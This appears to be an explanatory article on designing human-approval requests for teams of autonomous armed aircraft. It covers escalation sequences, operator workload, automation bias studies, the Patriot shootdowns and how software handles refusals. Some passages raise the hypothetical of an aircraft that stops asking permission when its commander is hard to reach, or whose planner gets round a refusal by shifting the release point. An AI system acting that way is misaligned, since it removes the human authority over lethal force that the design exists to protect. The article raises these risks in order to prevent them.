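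A designer can also plan a sequence of steps instead of relying on one default. Scerri and colleagues write such sequences with A for a decision by the software, H for a decision by a human and D for a change that allows more time to decide. They tested these sequences in the Electric Elves, software assistants that rescheduled meetings and ordered meals for a research group at the University of Southern California. An earlier, rigid version "failed dramatically". The new version ran around the clock for months and made many thousands of choices about who should decide, sometimes transferring a decision several times when a user didn't respond.

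For the move to tracking, the sequence could be HDA. The aircraft ask the operator, circle near the vehicle for another minute if there is no answer, and then follow it. For weapon release, it could be HDH, in which the aircraft ask the general, hold at a distance, and then ask a deputy with the same authority. If the deputy doesn't answer either, they drop the proposal.

A sequence for weapon release must never contain an A, the step where the system decides for itself. The Electric Elves weighed the benefits and drawbacks of handing a decision to a person, and made more decisions themselves as the drawbacks grew. An armed aircraft that worked this way might stop asking for permission when its commander was hard to reach. Scerri and colleagues added safety constraints that let users forbid particular actions regardless of the calculation, and weapon release without human approval should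 be one of the forbidden actions.

### How many requests one operator can answer

Even well-written requests fail if they arrive faster than the operator can answer them. Engineers can use queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, to estimate how long requests will wait. Mobility Engineering's *Queuing Model for Supervisory Control of Unmanned Autonomous Vehicles* applies the theory to an operator who supervises aircraft, boats and underwater vehicles in a simulation.

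Suppose that each of the four aircraft sends a request once every 180 seconds on average, at random moments, and the operator takes 20 seconds on average to answer. The answer times follow an exponential distribution, which means that most are short and a few are long. If λ is the number of requests arriving per second and μ is the number the operator could answer per second without a break, then

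Share of time busy = λ/μ

Mean time to an answer = 1/(μ − λ)

With four aircraft, λ is 4/180, or about 0.022, and μ is 1/20, or 0.05. The operator is busy 44 per cent of the time, and an answer takes 36 seconds on average, including 16 seconds in the queue.

| Aircraft | Requests an hour | Operator busy | Mean time to an answer | Requests still unanswered after 60 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 80 | 44% | 36 seconds | 19% |
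| 6 | 120 | 67% | 60 seconds | 37% |
| 8 | 160 | 89% | 180 seconds | 72% |
| 9 | 180 | 100% | Keeps growing | Nearly all, eventually |

Doubling the aircraft from four to eight doubles the work but makes the average answer take five times as long, because the operator has little spare time to clear a backlog. The last column assumes that the operator answers requests in order and that late requests stay in the queue.

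Overload also changes the effect of each kind of request. With eight aircraft and a 60-second limit, the aircraft would act on most consultation requests set to "proceed" before the operator answered. Most permission requests would lapse, and the aircraft would spend much of their time circling.

More than a third of answers take longer than the mean, so the mean is a poor guide to the operator delay allowance. To cover 95 per cent of answers, the planner would need to allow about 108 seconds with four aircraft and nine minutes with eight. Much of the evidence for a strike would be stale after nine minutes.

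These figures are illustrative, and real delays can be shorter or longer. The formula assumes that requests keep arriving at the same rate however many are waiting. If each aircraft instead waits for an answer before asking again, and sends its next request 180 seconds later on average, the mean time with eight aircraft falls to about 45 seconds. But requests also tend to arrive together. If an enemy radar comes on and four aircraft ask at once, the last answer takes about 80 seconds even if the operator was idle.

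The calculation also leaves out the time an operator needs to keep track of the mission. *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (2014) found that including waiting times cut the predicted number of aircraft one person could control by up to 67 per cent, which would reduce a prediction of twelve aircraft to four. The largest delays came from operators losing track of the situation. The predicted number still fell by 36 per cent when the aircraft acted unless the operator intervened, so operators need to pay attention even when aircraft don't request permission.

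QinetiQ's software could make each aircraft seek approval for every action, according to FlightGlobal. That might suit one aircraft on a test flight, but requests from four would soon overwhelm an operator. *GURU* (2026), which describes a system for supervising teams of aircraft, argues that one person can't choose routes, prevent collisions, assign objectives and repair radio links for every aircraft before the situation changes. It proposes that people set the mission's intent and limits, handle exceptions and give authorisation. It cites DARPA's CODE programme, in which one commander supervised several cooperating aircraft.

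A designer can turn this into a time budget. Suppose the operator may spend a third of each hour, or 1,200 seconds, answering requests. That is enough for 60 answers of 20 seconds each. If a weapon release takes three minutes to judge, six releases use 1,080 seconds and leave time for only six short answers. All the aircraft on the team share the budget, so each one added leaves fewer requests for the others.

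The launcher mission, with four requests over several hours, is well within the budget. If a mission exceeds the budget, the designer should first look for consultation requests that rarely change the outcome and turn them into notifications. Cutting the average answer time to ten seconds would also help, bringing the mean time with eight aircraft down to 18 seconds, but it would halve the time people have to think. If the permission requests alone exceed the budget, the operator has too many aircraft.

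## Making sure the operator can give a considered answer

An operator with few requests and plenty of time can still approve a strike without studying the pictures. The software holds the weapon until the operator approves, but it can't detect whether the operator judged the case or only pressed the button. Boardman and McNeish, in *Context Appropriate Human Involvement Across the AI System Lifecycle*, use the term "nominal human control" for cases where the operator only presses the button. Designers include such a person mainly to satisfy a policy. The person has too little time, understanding or power to affect what the system does, but may still be blamed for it.

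Boardman and McNeish, who work at the British defence ministry's research laboratory, describe six things a person needs for real control: a free choice between courses of action, a means of changing what the system does, enough time, an accurate picture of the situation, an understanding of the system, and some ability to predict its behaviour. All six are matters of degree. A button marked "refuse" gives the operator only a means of changing what the system does.

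Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's proposal without checking it properly, sometimes even when other evidence contradicts it. The opposite fault, algorithm aversion, is rejecting a machine's advice even when it is more reliable than the alternative. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, note that automation bias can lead people either to follow wrong advice or to fail to act because the machine gave no alert. A permission request gives some protection against wrong advice, because the operator can refuse, but it does little about missing alerts. If no aircraft reports a bus beside a launcher, an operator who only answers requests won't look for one.

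### How much a yes is worth

An operator's approval is informative only if the operator is more likely to approve good proposals than bad ones. Suppose software proposes 100 strikes, 92 on the right target and 8 on the wrong one. The table compares three hypothetical operators.

| Operator | Right targets approved | Wrong targets approved | Share of approvals that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 92 | 8 | 92% |
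| Refuses half the proposals at random | 46 | 4 | 92% |
| Checks, approving 90% of the right targets and 25% of the wrong ones | 83 | 2 | 98% |

The second operator looks sceptical and causes half as many wrong strikes as the first. But a yes from either of them adds nothing to what the software had already worked out. In symbols,

Odds that the target is right after a yes = odds before × P(yes | right) / P(yes | wrong)

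where P(yes | right) is the chance that the operator approves a right target. The odds before anyone answers are 92 to 8, or 11.5 to 1. For the operator who checks, the fraction is 0.90/0.25, or 3.6, which raises the odds to about 41 to 1. For the other two it is exactly 1.

An approval rate, high or low, doesn't show whether operators have automation bias or are reviewing proposals carefully, since a high rate may only mean that the proposals were good. An experiment has to include wrong proposals and count how many the participants catch.

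### Waiting for consent or acting unless vetoed

Ruff and colleagues (2002) compared aircraft that wait for consent with aircraft that act unless the operator vetoes the action. Twelve people supervised one, two or four simulated aircraft under each arrangement, and also controlled them manually. For some participants, the software's advice was wrong 5 per cent of the time.

Rebensky, Carmody and colleagues report in *Teammates Instead of Tools* that consent worked best. Manual control did not reduce the operators' work, while the veto arrangement reduced it so much that they could "slack off" and not realise what was happening until it was too late. Operators also neglected to monitor the aircraft when their other work peaked, which is a serious weakness because a veto depends on someone noticing in time. However, the sample was only twelve people, and the aircraft of 2002 made simpler decisions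 than today's.

Rebensky and colleagues ran a larger experiment with 41 civilians, more than half of whom had never flown a drone. In each of four five-minute missions, participants each supervised four simulated drones searching for soldiers along possible convoy routes. The drones found objects and, depending on the arrangement, helped to label them as friendly, enemy or neutral. At the end of each mission, the participant chose a route for the convoy.

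| Arrangement | What the drones did about each label | Targets correctly identified | Workload score | Participants who chose a wrong route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manual | Nothing | 84% | 61 | 4 |
| Advice | Suggested one | 85% | 61 | 0 |
| Consent | Filled it in and waited for the person to confirm or change it | 89% | 54 | 1 |
| Veto | Filled it in and filed it, leaving the person free to change it | 89% | 53 | 2 |

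Consent and veto produced equal overall scores. But every mission included deliberate drone errors, and participants left more wrong labels uncorrected under veto than under consent or advice. Under veto, they also found fewer of the targets the drones had missed than under consent, advice or even manual control, although veto gave them the most time to look.

The overall score doesn't show this because the drones were right so often. They found 24 of the 26 targets and labelled 22 of them correctly, so someone who accepted every label and never looked for missed targets would still have scored about 85 per cent.

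Some features of the design make the result hard to apply to weapons. The drones acted at once, and their "veto" was a notification followed by a chance to correct the label. A correction after a strike would come too late. The researchers also excluded six people whose trust or distrust of the drones was far from the average, and those people may have been the most prone to the faults in question. Five minutes is too short for boredom to set in, so performance could well be worse on a real watch of several hours.

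Both experiments still suggest that people catch more of the software's mistakes when it must wait for their consent. This is a good reason to make the system wait wherever a mistake would matter, and not to treat the chance to veto an action as a faster equivalent of consent.

### Redirecting missiles on paper

Waiting for a person doesn't help if the person copies the machine's answer. Mary Cummings, an engineer then at MIT, studied this problem for the Tactical Tomahawk, a cruise missile that the US Navy was designing so that controllers could redirect it in flight. Up to 128 missiles might be in the air in a single strike. When a new target appeared, a controller would have to decide which missile to send, with only minutes before some of the missiles flew out of reach.

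Cummings and Guerlain, in *The Decision Ladder as an Automation Planning Tool*, tested 64 engineering students with a paper version of the display, a grid of missiles and targets that showed how long the controller had to make each possible switch. The students saw only the grid in one trial, and in the other they also saw circles that ranked the candidate missiles, from black for the best fit to white for a poor fit. For half the students, the top-ranked missile was the wrong choice, because they had received intelligence that the ranking software could not take into account.

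The missile ranking made the students faster but not significantly more accurate overall. When the top-ranked missile was wrong, they were just as fast as when it was right but made significantly more mistakes (p = 0.024), and many didn't use the information they had for rejecting the recommendation.

Cummings and Guerlain accept that this doesn't establish cause and effect. The students with the conflicting intelligence may also have faced a harder problem, since they had one more fact to weigh. But the designers' response is a good example of how to handle a doubtful result. For the next version of the display, they let software find every missile that could reach the target, but removed the recommendations and left the choice to the controller.

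That division also suits the launcher mission. Software can list which of the four aircraft have enough fuel and the right bomb, and a person can then decide whether to strike and which aircraft to use.

### What cadets and soldiers did in 2025 and 2026

For a long time, studies of automation bias tested students and civilians but almost never soldiers. Two recent studies did test soldiers, and both found less automation bias than many legal and ethical writers had assumed.

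In May 2025, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin asked 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, to identify ten aircraft each. The cadets had seven or ten seconds to decide from an aircraft's wings and tail whether it belonged to their own side or an adversary, and part of the picture was sometimes hidden. In some rounds they received no advice. In the others, they received advice from an "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst", which was sometimes wrong. The researchers told them whether the adviser was well tested or still in testing, and the cadets could keep or change their first answer.

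The researchers compared the cadets with 702 members of the public from nine countries who had done the same task in 2022. All were 25 or younger and had attended university. The cadets changed their answers 14 per cent of the time, compared with 23 per cent for the public. According to Defense One (2026), the cadets were less than half as likely to follow a mistaken machine.

Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and familiarity with AI explain the difference, but admit that they can't prove it. A simpler explanation for at least part of it is that the cadets were better at the task. In the practice rounds, before anyone gave advice, the cadets identified 77 per cent of the aircraft correctly and the public 52 per cent, barely better than chance. People who are guessing have good reason to take advice. If skill at the task is what protected the cadets, an army should train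 its operators to recognise launchers before it trains them to be wary of software.

The second study came closer to testing an actual permission request. *Black Box Warfare* (2026) reports two experiments that used a close copy of a military targeting system with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. It appeared in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution* in July and was brought to wider notice by Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026). Participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from software, according to an earlier summary by one of the researchers, the law lecturer Yahli Shereshevsky, in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026). The gap was widest when the strike was likely to harm many civilians, and it disappeared when participants received more detailed information.

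Shereshevsky found no automation bias, but warns that this is one study with clear limitations. An important one here is that the summary describes how willing people were to approve strikes, which doesn't show whether they could tell good proposals from bad ones. It is also unclear whether more detail helped participants judge the strike or only made the software more persuasive. A designer who adds explanations to a request should check that they lower the approval rate for wrong proposals as well as raise it for right ones.

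The two studies' results also differ. In the aircraft task, both cadets and civilians were most likely to change their minds when the advice came from a well-tested algorithm, whereas the Israeli personnel preferred human sources. The stakes may explain this, since naming an aircraft in a survey harms nobody and people seem to become warier of software when they imagine approving deaths. If so, the same operator might approve a consultation about following a vehicle without much scrutiny, then distrust a sound request to release a weapon. Neither study tested people who were tired, under fire or answering dozens of requests a day.

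What happens in real operations is harder to establish. According to early reports, operators of Lavender, a system Israel used to propose targets in Gaza, had only seconds to decide on each one. Kahn and colleagues consider those reports probably wrong and point instead to the level of confidence that commanders accepted in identifying targets. The operator is in a weak position under either account. If a commander accepts less certain identifications, the operator receives more wrong proposals and may never learn what the threshold is.

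### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Patriot is a US Army missile system that tracks aircraft and missiles by radar and shoots them down. In its automatic mode, it fires at anything that meets set criteria unless a person halts it. In its semi-automatic mode, it identifies threats, but a person must order each engagement, so each one requires a permission request.

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado, killing both crew members, and ten days later an American F/A-18, killing its pilot. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) recounts that in some of that year's friendly-fire incidents, the battery was in semi-automatic mode and an operator approved the system's request to engage a wrongly identified aircraft.

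The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's performance in 2005 and blamed a chain of human and mechanical failures. It judged the system's operating philosophy, procedures, displays and software poorly suited to the mission. The crew that shot down the Tornado had about a minute to decide whether to fire. The British inquiry found that the battery had mistaken the aircraft for a missile that homes in on radars, and that the aircraft's friend-or-foe signal was probably not working.

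Army guidance from 2002 had made automatic operation the default because ballistic missiles leave very little time for a decision. Crews carried the habit of acting quickly into airspace with many friendly aircraft. Critics faulted the training, which emphasised "rote drills" over judgment, and Patriot's reputation from the 1991 Gulf War gave crews another reason to trust it. According to Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, operators learned a bias towards "reacting quickly, engaging early, and trusting the system without question".

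Almost everything around the operators encouraged them to approve requests quickly, so it would be too simple to call them careless. If an inquiry blamed only the person at the console, the next crew would have the same display, the same drills and the same minute to decide.

The US Navy took the opposite approach with Aegis, a similar defence system for ships. It gave several sailors the job of identifying each aircraft, even in automatic modes, and trained them to expect that equipment can fail. In July 1988, the cruiser USS *Vincennes*, which was using Aegis, shot down an Iranian airliner during a fight with Iranian boats, killing 290 people. The crew had reported a descending military aircraft, although Aegis correctly showed that it was civilian and climbing.

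Having more people in the loop did not save the airliner from this error, which Kahn has described in two ways. According to the 2026 paper on the cadets, the crew rejected the system's output, which would be undue distrust. According to the earlier account with Probasco and Kinoshita, the crew apparently failed to recognise the output, which would be a misreading under extreme stress. A crew that distrusts a good display needs evidence of how reliable it is, while a crew that misreads one needs a plainer display.

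### What helps people to judge

Showing the operator evidence instead of a verdict has some of the best support. Besides the missile study, Cummings and Guerlain cite an experiment by Sarter and Schroeder (2001) with pilots whose aircraft were icing up. Pilots did better with correct advice than with no advice, but worse with wrong advice. Sarter and Schroeder therefore recommended displays that show the state of the aircraft rather than tell the pilot what to do, unless the advice is perfectly reliable. This evidence is good but indirect, because it comes from cockpits and classrooms.

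Evidence is independent only if it could have contradicted the software's conclusion. A second picture from the same camera, chosen by the same software, provides almost no check. A picture from another aircraft is better, and a report from a unit on the ground is better still. In the West Point experiment, the cadets had to commit to their own answer before they saw the advice. That procedure might also work as a safeguard, though nobody tested it as one. A strike display could show the pictures first and have the approving authority identify the vehicle before it shows the software's label. This would take perhaps ten seconds more, and it would reveal when the approving authority can't tell a launcher from a fuel tanker.

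People also need time to use the evidence. Ruff and Calhoun (2013), in *Human Supervision of Multiple Autonomous Vehicles*, describe US Air Force experiments in which operators took longer to plan routes when the software did more of the work, because they stopped to check advice they knew was imperfect. In a weapon system, the request is made so that the operator will do this checking, even though it takes longer. Participants in the drone experiment admitted that they would have to trust the drone if they had no time to check its advice.

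A short delay can be worthwhile if it shows the operator something useful. In another of the Air Force experiments, operators switched between the cameras of two distant aircraft. One version of the display pulled back to a wide view from above and then flew in to the second aircraft, which took about seven and a half seconds, instead of cutting straight to the new picture. The results suggested that this transition helps people decide where to point the new camera. An operator who has been following aircraft 1 when aircraft 3 requests a weapon release also needs to get their bearings. These results don't show how long a person needs to judge a strike, and extra time won't help someone who has no reason to doubt the proposal, like the students with the wrong missile ranking, who didn't slow down.

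Sending fewer requests creates that time, as the queueing calculation showed, but software can increase the number of requests. In Shereshevsky's illustration, a human-led process might identify a hundred lawful targets in a year, while software could produce fifty in a day. Reviewing fifty at ten minutes each would take one person more than eight hours without a break. The evidence that heavy workload harms supervision is fairly strong, but fewer requests won't necessarily lead to more careful answers. If designers remove the doubtful requests, nearly all the rest will be right, and people check less when a machine is nearly always right. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera (2016), which found more errors of automation bias with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied.

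The obvious answer to that problem is to have operators practice with wrong requests. In a simulator, instructors could make one request in ten believably wrong, for example by having the system misidentify a fuel tanker under netting or rely on a picture that is two minutes old. They should also record refusals of good requests, because a trainee can catch every bad one by refusing everything. The idea fits the review's finding and the criticism of Patriot's drills, but the support is only moderate because neither the Patriot case nor the cadets' results isolate the effect of this kind of practice. Instructors should keep deliberately wrong requests out of live missions, where they would distract from real targets.

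In the War on the Rocks essay *A Rulebook for Surprises*, Search (2026) argues that current manuals and directives teach operators only to approve or veto actions that follow from pre-programmed rules, which leaves instructors little material for teaching other kinds of supervision. Major Greg Search is a test pilot and was the first in the US Air Force to operate the YFQ-42A, one of its new drone wingmen. Newer software finds its own solutions, so an operator has to judge whether a surprising action is a good solution or a malfunction.

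On the first live flight of that software in one of these aircraft, it was supposed to hold a height and speed inside a mapped area, but it turned the wrong way. Search ordered a pre-planned heading to lower the risk of a mid-air collision. An expert on the software was on call throughout, which no combat pilot can expect. Search fears that operators without such guidance will reject whatever they don't understand, which would be undue distrust on a large scale.

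Search proposes a manual for all aircraft using the same software. It would rate tasks by how hard they are for the machine, which may have little to do with how hard they are for a person. For example, a rectangular patrol might be easy for the machine until one corner is closed. Simulators would show where the software is reliable, and the ratings would allow for how busy the operator is, since a pilot chasing an enemy fighter might manage one instruction every five minutes. This is one pilot's untested proposal, but it would give an operator better grounds for an answer than instinct. The advice to welcome surprises should not extend to weapons. Search expects people to keep control of target selection and weapon use, and an operator who doesn't understand why an aircraft has requested a strike has a good reason to refuse.

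Operators also need to know which tasks are waiting for them. Ruff and Calhoun found that people assigned jobs to aircraft and then planned routes faster when these two linked tasks had similar levels of automation than when only one was highly automated. A follow-up with a heavier workload gave further evidence that mixed levels lead people to act on mistaken beliefs about what the software is doing. This is a problem for any scheme, including PACT, that sets a separate authority level for each task. An operator who has just handled three consultation requests where the software proceeds without a reply may assume that it will wait for a reply to the fourth message. Designers should use as few levels as they can and show on every request what the software will do if the operator doesn't reply.

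Freedom to say no has the least experimental support, although it may matter most. None of these experiments varied the consequences of refusing for the operator. The argument for it is partly legal. Shereshevsky points out that the law of war permits attacks on lawful targets but does not require them, and that armies often hold back for moral or practical reasons. A considered answer therefore includes deciding whether a lawful strike is worth making. An operator can't do that if a commander counts strikes, or if refusing means filling in a form while approving takes one click. CIGI's *When Algorithms Accelerate War, What Happens to Human Judgment?* also recommends that governments give operators training, time, authority and institutional support. Commanders can show that operators are free to refuse by backing the first one who refuses a strike that turns out to have been worth making.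 Operators who refuse because they are unsure need the same protection.

### People shoot the wrong targets too

Efforts to help the operator give a considered answer assume that the operator's judgment is worth having. Critics can argue that people make terrible mistakes on their own, and that a machine that makes fewer should not have to ask an operator first.

*We Shot the Wrong People* (Ramos, 2026) gives a painful example. In August 2009, Ray Ramos was leading a platoon of US Army Rangers in the mountains of eastern Afghanistan, twenty hours into a firefight. Radio intercepts indicated that the enemy was closing in, snipers reported movement through their scopes, and a machine-gun team confirmed it. Ramos authorised them to fire. They hit the wrong location and wounded two Rangers.

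Ramos nevertheless wants people to keep the decision. Software might have helped that day by combining sensor data and flagging contradictions. Autonomous weapons may also work at sea or high in the air, where the surroundings are simpler. In a ruined street, a child crouching by the road may be playing, hiding, hurt or planting a bomb. Ramos argues that telling these apart takes judgment about intent and context, which software lacks however much data it has.

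That argument is weaker than it looks, because it bases a rule that has to last for decades on a claim about what machines can never do. Software may well get better at judging what is happening on a street, and Ramos's own judgment failed despite good information and excellent soldiers.

A better reply is that a permission request adds a person to the machine rather than replacing it, so the question is whether the two together do better than the machine alone. Suppose the software is wrong about only 2 targets in 100, and an operator catches one of those errors but also refuses 5 per cent of the 98 good strikes. The check prevents one wrong strike and blocks about five right ones, so it is worth having if a wrong strike is more than about five times as bad as a missed opportunity. The check is clearly worth having when the target is a truck on a busy road, since a mistake could kill a busload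 of people and the truck may be there again tomorrow, but not when the targets are missiles heading towards a ship.

The operator in this example only has to notice some of the software's mistakes, not be more accurate than it overall. That depends on having different information than the software has. Ramos had three sources that agreed, but they may not have been independent, because men who have just heard that the enemy is closing in are likely to see an enemy in any movement. An operator who sees only what the software has selected is in much the same position.

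A software fault can also affect far more decisions than one person's misjudgement. If the fault is in recognising fuel tankers, every aircraft with the same update could make the same mistake on the same night. People who review each case separately have a chance of noticing the pattern and preventing further errors.

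## Handling a refusal

A refusal stops an action but doesn't settle what the aircraft does next. The target is still there, so a planner that ranked the strike first would rank it first again a second later, and the general would receive the same request over and over unless something prevented it. But if the software drops the proposal for good, a launcher may escape when the general only wanted a better picture before deciding.

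### Four ways of not getting a yes

A system that records a refusal, a refusal for now, silence and a revocation all as "not approved" will handle at least three of them badly. A refusal is an explicit no. A refusal for now is a no with an invitation to ask again at a given time or after a given event. Silence is no answer at all, and a revocation withdraws permission already given.

A temporary refusal is easy to confuse with a conditional approval. "Yes, once the bus has gone" is an approval, and the aircraft may release its weapon when the road is clear. "Not until the bus has gone" is a refusal, and when the bus has gone the aircraft may only send another request. The two replies sound almost alike over a bad radio link, so the display should have a separate button for each, and the software should treat an unclear reply as a refusal.

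If the general doesn't answer, the aircraft can reasonably ask a deputy with the same authority. If the general has refused, asking the deputy gives the aircraft a second chance at approval, and the deputy may overrule the general without knowing it. The aircraft should therefore ask the deputy only if it includes the general's refusal in the request.

| Answer | After a request to release a weapon | After a request to stop searching and follow a vehicle |
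|---|---|---|
| Refusal | Don't release; keep following from a distance if orders allow | Keep searching and record where the vehicle was |
| Refusal for now | Don't release; watch for the time or event named, then send a new request | Keep searching and raise the matter again at the time or event named |
| Silence | Don't release; try another person entitled to answer, then drop the proposal | Apply the timeout default, which in the launcher mission is to follow the vehicle |
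| Revocation | Cancel the release and move away; if the weapon is already falling, divert it if possible and report if not | Return to the search, or consult again if fuel no longer allows it |

Revocation is the most urgent of the four because the aircraft may already be acting. Mercier and colleagues represent a permission as a resource, like energy or a piece of information, with a start time, an end time and a record of where it came from. Each task lists the resources it needs. To revoke a permission, the software can set its end time to now and stop every task that needed it, which may include tasks other than the strike itself. For example, if a second aircraft is jamming a radar to clear the way for the strike, it should stop too, because jamming gives away its position and no longer serves a purpose.

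Mercier and colleagues also criticize most studies for having the machine accept an operator's inputs without checking them, although operators make mistakes. The criticism is fair for many commands, but a mistaken revocation usually leads only to a missed chance, so the aircraft should obey it first and query it afterwards, for example if the operator seems to have stopped aircraft 2 when aircraft 3 was the one attacking.

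Revoking a permission should also be easier than giving one. An operator who sees a child beside a targeted truck should be able to cancel a general's approval immediately, but only the general, or someone with equal authority, can approve the strike again. If the operator then reports that the road is clear, the original approval should stay cancelled, because the evidence behind it is out of date by then.

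Software also has to determine what the person refused. Myers and Morley divide their software's decisions into whether to respond to an event at all, which plan to use and how to fill in the plan's details. A general who refuses to let an aircraft drop a large bomb on a truck may be rejecting any attack, the choice of weapon or the timing. Their scheme moves on to the next plan after every refusal, in effect treating the objection as one to the plan alone. For weapon release, it is safer to treat a refusal as covering the target, whatever the weapon, unless the person narrows it, because otherwise the planner could bypass the refusal by moving the release point fifty metres.

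A refused phase change needs the same care, because the operator may mean "Don't follow that vehicle" or "Don't leave the search." The aircraft can propose following another vehicle in the first case, but in the second, a new proposal five minutes later will irritate the operator.

### What QinetiQ's operators disliked

In the first design used in QinetiQ's trials, the software recorded only that the operator had rejected a proposal, and it suppressed that proposal so that it would not return immediately. This was a reasonable precaution, since a planner given the same inputs produces the same proposal.

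The operators felt pressed to answer, and when they were unsure they rejected the proposal. They meant something like "I can't tell yet", but the software stored the rejection as permanent and never proposed the step again, which later annoyed them.

The mistake was to let the suppression continue after the doubt was resolved, and the operators shouldn't be blamed for it. An operator who can't tell a launcher from a fuel tanker should reject a strike, and under a time limit every unresolved doubt leads to a rejection or no answer. The problem is worse if the operator has had no earlier say. According to FlightGlobal, planners could give QinetiQ's aircraft so much freedom that the operator kept only the final authority for weapon release. The operator then has to account for every doubt about the search, the identification and the approach in one answer at the end.

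The operators also disliked that the system gathered no information while it paused. No aircraft moved to get a view that might have settled the question, so the operator learned nothing new during the pause.

These are complaints, so they don't show how many good proposals the operators lost or how many bad ones they stopped. But they identify two faults a designer can check for in any system: a refusal that never expires and a wait that nobody uses.

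An "unsure" button would help a little by recording doubt separately from refusal, but the aircraft would still have no information about what to look for.

### Working out what the person lacked

In QinetiQ's redesign, the operator and the software share a goal, such as finding out whether a truck is a launcher and dealing with it if it is. Refusing a strike doesn't end that job, so the software looks for whatever is keeping the operator from giving an informed answer.

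After a refusal, the system identifies what evidence the person lacked. Sometimes an aircraft already has that evidence but never sent it, perhaps because the link was slow. If nobody has it, an aircraft has to go and look.

The operator can also correct a classification in the record shared with the software. If the record lists the truck as a launcher and the operator changes it to "fuel tanker", the correction gives the software the reason for the refusal. The planner then has no basis for proposing the strike, so the operator doesn't need to suppress it separately. If a later picture shows that the truck was a launcher after all, the planner can propose the strike again. QinetiQ added this option in a redesign, because the first design only let the operator block the proposal.

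QinetiQ's redesign is a clear improvement on trying the next plan. Myers and Morley assumed that their software already had the knowledge it needed for its tasks, and that the supervisor's guidance only adapted its behaviour to the supervisor's preferences. But an operator who refuses because the label is wrong is supplying a fact. Myers and Morley suggested, as future work, that the software might open a dialogue when guidance interfered with its goals, which is close to what QinetiQ's redesign does.

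A shared classification can't record every reason for a refusal. A general may agree that the truck is a launcher and still refuse because the strike would harm people nearby, or because it would disrupt negotiations that the aircraft has no information about. The record needs an entry for "classification correct, strike refused". Without one, a general in a hurry may relabel a launcher as a tanker to stop the proposals, and every aircraft on the team will then work from a false label.

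Software that looks for the evidence a person lacked when they refused may end up selecting whatever evidence would persuade them to say yes. It should instead look for the observation most likely to settle the matter either way. If the person corrects a vehicle's label, the correction should apply only to that vehicle, because applying a mistaken label to every similar truck would repeat one person's error across the whole search.

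### One refused strike in both designs

Suppose aircraft 3 has followed a truck since 14:05. The software puts the odds at 4 to 1 that the truck is a launcher and not a fuel tanker. At 14:28 the aircraft requests permission to bomb it, with a reply deadline of 14:32, when the truck could reach a village. The commander has a side view of the truck, but a launcher and a tanker would look much the same from that angle.

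Under the first design, the commander studies the picture, can't decide and rejects the proposal at 14:29. The software then suppresses the proposal. Aircraft 3 keeps following the truck from the same side. At 14:30 the road bends and the aircraft's camera records a launch rail at the back of the truck, but the software doesn't send another request. The truck enters the village at 14:32, and the commander learns about the rail when someone reviews the recording.

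Under the redesign, the commander gives the same answer at 14:29 but changes the classification from "launcher" to "unknown, rear not visible". No weapon can be released. The software finds that no aircraft has a picture of the rear, so it sends aircraft 3 around at a distance to get one. The picture arrives at 14:30.

If the picture shows a launch rail, the odds rise to 40 to 1, as in the earlier example. The aircraft sends a new request with the rear view and a line stating that the commander refused at 14:29 because the rear was not visible. The commander has about a minute and a half to answer and may still refuse. If the picture shows a hose fitting instead, the odds fall to 4 to 10, and the software reports the lower odds and doesn't ask again.

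Suppose that there are 100 trucks like this one, 80 of them launchers and 20 tankers, and that the commander rejects every strike because there is no rear view. The first design loses all 80 launchers. If the rear view shows a rail on 90 per cent of launchers, and the camera software mistakes something for a rail on 9 per cent of tankers, the redesign brings back 72 launchers and about 2 tankers for a second decision. The commander still has to catch those two tankers, which will be harder because the new evidence also wrongly suggests that they are launchers.

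The redesign needs time and a spare camera. If the truck had been one minute from the village, the picture would have come too late. If aircraft 3 had been unable to reach the right angle, another aircraft would have had to leave the search, which also calls for consultation.

### When the aircraft may ask again

The worked strike example suggests that after a refusal, an aircraft may ask again about the same target only if it has evidence that the person who refused did not have. The new request must show the earlier refusal, any reason given for it, and everything relevant that the aircraft have observed since, including evidence against the strike.

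| What has changed since the refusal | May the aircraft ask again? |
|---|---|
| A minute has passed | No |
| A new picture from the same angle shows the same thing | No |
| The software's confidence has risen from 80 to 84 per cent with no new observation | No |
| A rear view shows a launch rail | Yes |
| The bus that the general gave as the reason has driven away | Yes |
| The truck starts to raise a missile | Yes, at once |
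| The general has gone off duty | No, but the successor can see the refusal in the log |
| The aircraft has less fuel than the request stated | Yes, because the general may have relied on having time |

The rule fails when someone refuses a request by mistake. If the general pressed the wrong button, nothing new will happen on the ground, so the aircraft will not ask again. People should therefore be able to reopen any refused request from the log. The rule restricts the aircraft, so a person can change their mind without new evidence. Being able to reopen requests would also have helped QinetiQ's operators, who were annoyed at having to wait for a proposal that never came.

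The requirement to show everything matters because an aircraft that keeps taking pictures will eventually take a misleading one. If each picture of a tanker has a 10 per cent chance of appearing to show a launch rail, the chance that at least one of ten independent pictures will do so is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65 per cent. A general who receives only that picture will take it for strong evidence, although it looks like a trick of the light when seen with the other nine.

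Repeating a request without new evidence makes an approval less reliable, even if the operator doesn't get tired. In the previous section's example, the operator who checked each case approved 90 per cent of right targets and 25 per cent of wrong ones. Suppose that the aircraft may ask up to three times and that each answer is independent of the last. The chance of at least one approval rises to 99.9 per cent for a right target and 58 per cent for a wrong one. An approval then multiplies the odds that the target is right by only about 1.7, compared with 3.6 when the aircraft may ask only once.

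In that example, with 92 right and 8 wrong proposals, asking three times adds about nine right strikes and between two and three wrong ones. That might be tolerable against missiles over open sea. On a road with civilian traffic, the gain doesn't justify the extra wrong strikes, since an aircraft could recover many of the nine right ones by getting a better picture.

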